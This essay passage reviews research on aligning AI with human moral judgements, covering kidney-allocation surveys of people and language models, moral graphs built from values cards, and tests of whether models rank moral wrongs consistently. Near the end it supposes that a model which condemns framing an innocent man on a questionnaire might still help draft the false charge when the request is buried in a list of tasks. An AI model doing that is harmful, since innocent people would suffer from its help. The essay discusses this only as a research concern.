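Some of these findings can be built into the mathematical models. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage model. The first stage transforms each feature using a rule learned for each respondent. The rule might ignore the feature, count it only above a threshold, or give each extra unit less weight than the last, and it can depend on another feature, such as the patient's age. The second stage combines the results, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula.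 In tests on kidney allocation decisions, these models predicted choices at least as well as earlier models.

Learned rules are also easier to check, because a respondent can say whether a rule describes how she thinks. A rule may also give a clue to her reason. In the interviews, participants who considered patients' time on dialysis often counted it only from about five years, after learning that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Somebody concerned with fairness would have no obvious reason to start at five. But the clue is only indirect, and the two kinds of reason may produce the same rule until the data include a case like that of the heavy drinker who is now sober.

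*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) extends this kind of work to heart transplants.

### Language models on the same patients

A language model can answer questions about who should get a kidney without special training, because it has already learned from a large amount of human writing. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models the questions that people had answered in earlier studies.

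The models' choices usually matched the majority's in easy cases. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices matched less often when considerations conflicted. People generally put age before drinking habits, but would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts, while several other models put drinking habits before age. Unlike most people, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose patients with fewer dependents.

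The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs, about 17% of human answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers were minority ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figure comes mostly from different people disagreeing, and one person answering 60 times might be nearly as uniform as a model. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one system repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the range of views among the people it serves. That is reasonable if the system is meant to represent public opinion. If it actually allocates kidneys, it is less clear that a patient should be denied one because the system happened to give a minority answer that time.

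Their findings on indecision are harder to dismiss. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", made little difference. A doctor who consulted such a system would get a confident answer in cases where many people would hesitate.

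Training models on human choices helped them predict further choices. Each of 132 people decided between 40 pairs of patients, and the researchers trained four smaller models on the first 30 decisions and tested them on the last 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of people's choices to 77%. A simple decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, did as well without a language model. No model given only the patients' details could have reached 100%, since people disagreed about the same patients.

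When the training data included coin flips, which people used when they were undecided, the language models began to answer with coin flips too, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

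### Collecting values instead of verdicts

A different approach is to ask people what they care about and train the machine on their answers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a "moral graph". The process starts with a question somebody might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviews participants about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering her, and writes the results on "values cards". One participant might want the chatbot to help her make her own choice without pushing an agenda, while another might want it to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then compare cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Each comparison becomes an arrow in the graph, so that a model can later favour values that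 many arrows point to.

They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining a value as something we use in making choices that matters to us for more than its usefulness. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you want it to be open and to be a place where you can talk intimately, but only the second shows what you value. This definition would help with the two rules about punishment, because "Is he innocent?" could go on a values card, while "Would anyone find out?" seems merely practical. It wouldn't settle which moral concerns should take priority, since "Will fewer people die?" could go on a card too.

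In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although the researchers hadn't told anyone to treat these people as experts.

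These results are encouraging evidence that people accept the process, but they don't show that the values at the top of the graph are wise. The graph relies on participants' judgements that one value is wiser than another, and it doesn't record their reasons. The interviewing model may also misstate participants' values, and people sometimes defend views they never held. The trial didn't train a chatbot on the graph, so it couldn't show whether the extra information improves a machine's behaviour.

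Tests of language models have moved in the same direction. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates how models reason about moral cases as well as the outcomes they reach, and it doesn't assume a single correct moral outlook. Such a test could distinguish a model that rejects the framing because the man is innocent from one that rejects it because the secret might leak. But somebody has to decide what good reasoning includes, as Kohlberg's scorers did. A model can also write an excellent argument that had little influence on its answer, as people can.

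### Do language models weigh anything?

Researchers now distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives acceptable answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the morally relevant facts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a minimal condition for competence. If a model judges disloyalty worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than unfairness, it should also judge disloyalty worse than unfairness. This condition is called transitivity, and no ranking of wrongs could produce choices that violate it.

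The researchers gave five language models pairs of one-sentence vignettes and asked which described the worse wrong. The vignettes covered seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which makes 21 possible pairs. There were six sets of vignettes, from the most to the least severe, and the models saw every pair in both orders. Each model produced 12 sets of choices, for a total of 60.

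In 36 of the 60, the model's choices fitted a single ranking. Random choices across the 21 pairs would do so only about once in 400 attempts. But the rankings were mostly weak, and the model gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 90% in every pair in only 8 of the 60. When the researchers swapped the order of the two vignettes, the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. With one set of vignettes, the model Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least serious in the other.

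Averaging each model's answers over all 12 sets hid these differences. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two wrongs at the top and bottom. Yet the averaged rankings matched none of the separate ones. Averaging may remove the effect of presentation order and reveal a model's underlying tendency, just as ten questionnaire items measure a person better than one. But the average doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot for advice, because she gets one answer to one wording.

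The ranking may also reflect the choice of vignettes, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts in every set. The researchers had the models answer without reasoning first, because they needed to read the probabilities of the first word. A model that works through the case before answering might be more consistent.

Even a consistent ranking wouldn't show how a model behaves when given a task. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which the values that models reported did not predict their later judgements, and Dickerson and colleagues cite work that found discrepancies between models' stated moral beliefs and their later decisions. So a model that rates framing an innocent man as wrong on a questionnaire might still help to draft the false charge if an official included it in a list of 40 tasks. Researchers can test this more freely with models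 than with people because a simulated case harms no one, although a simulation that is too crude amounts to another vignette.

### The case for simple labels

Despite these problems, simple labels have advantages. They are cheap enough to collect from people whom nobody would otherwise consult, and fewer than 4,000 choices raised Qwen-3-14B's accuracy by 19 percentage points. Levine and colleagues point out that machines, like people, often lack the time and information to work out what everyone affected would agree to. They suggest that a system should use stored judgements or rules when these are good enough, and more demanding methods, including discussion among real people, when a case is new or a lot is at stake. On this view, labels are a sensible starting point for routine decisions if the system can recognise cases that aren't routine.

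Labels are also comparable. Everyone in the kidney studies answered the same questions, so researchers could discover that people changed their minds and disagreed with each other, and that language models' answers differed less. They could not have measured any of this from 20 free conversations about 20 different patients.

Finally, other people can check models trained on survey answers. If a hospital published its survey questions, the answers and the weights it calculated from them, a patient could see how many points she had lost for drinking and object that the number was too high. This defence works best for small models. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that tracing how any one comparison influenced a reply is very hard in a chatbot trained on human comparisons. Even with the published weights, the patient's best objection may concern something the survey left out, such as her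 having been sober for ten years.
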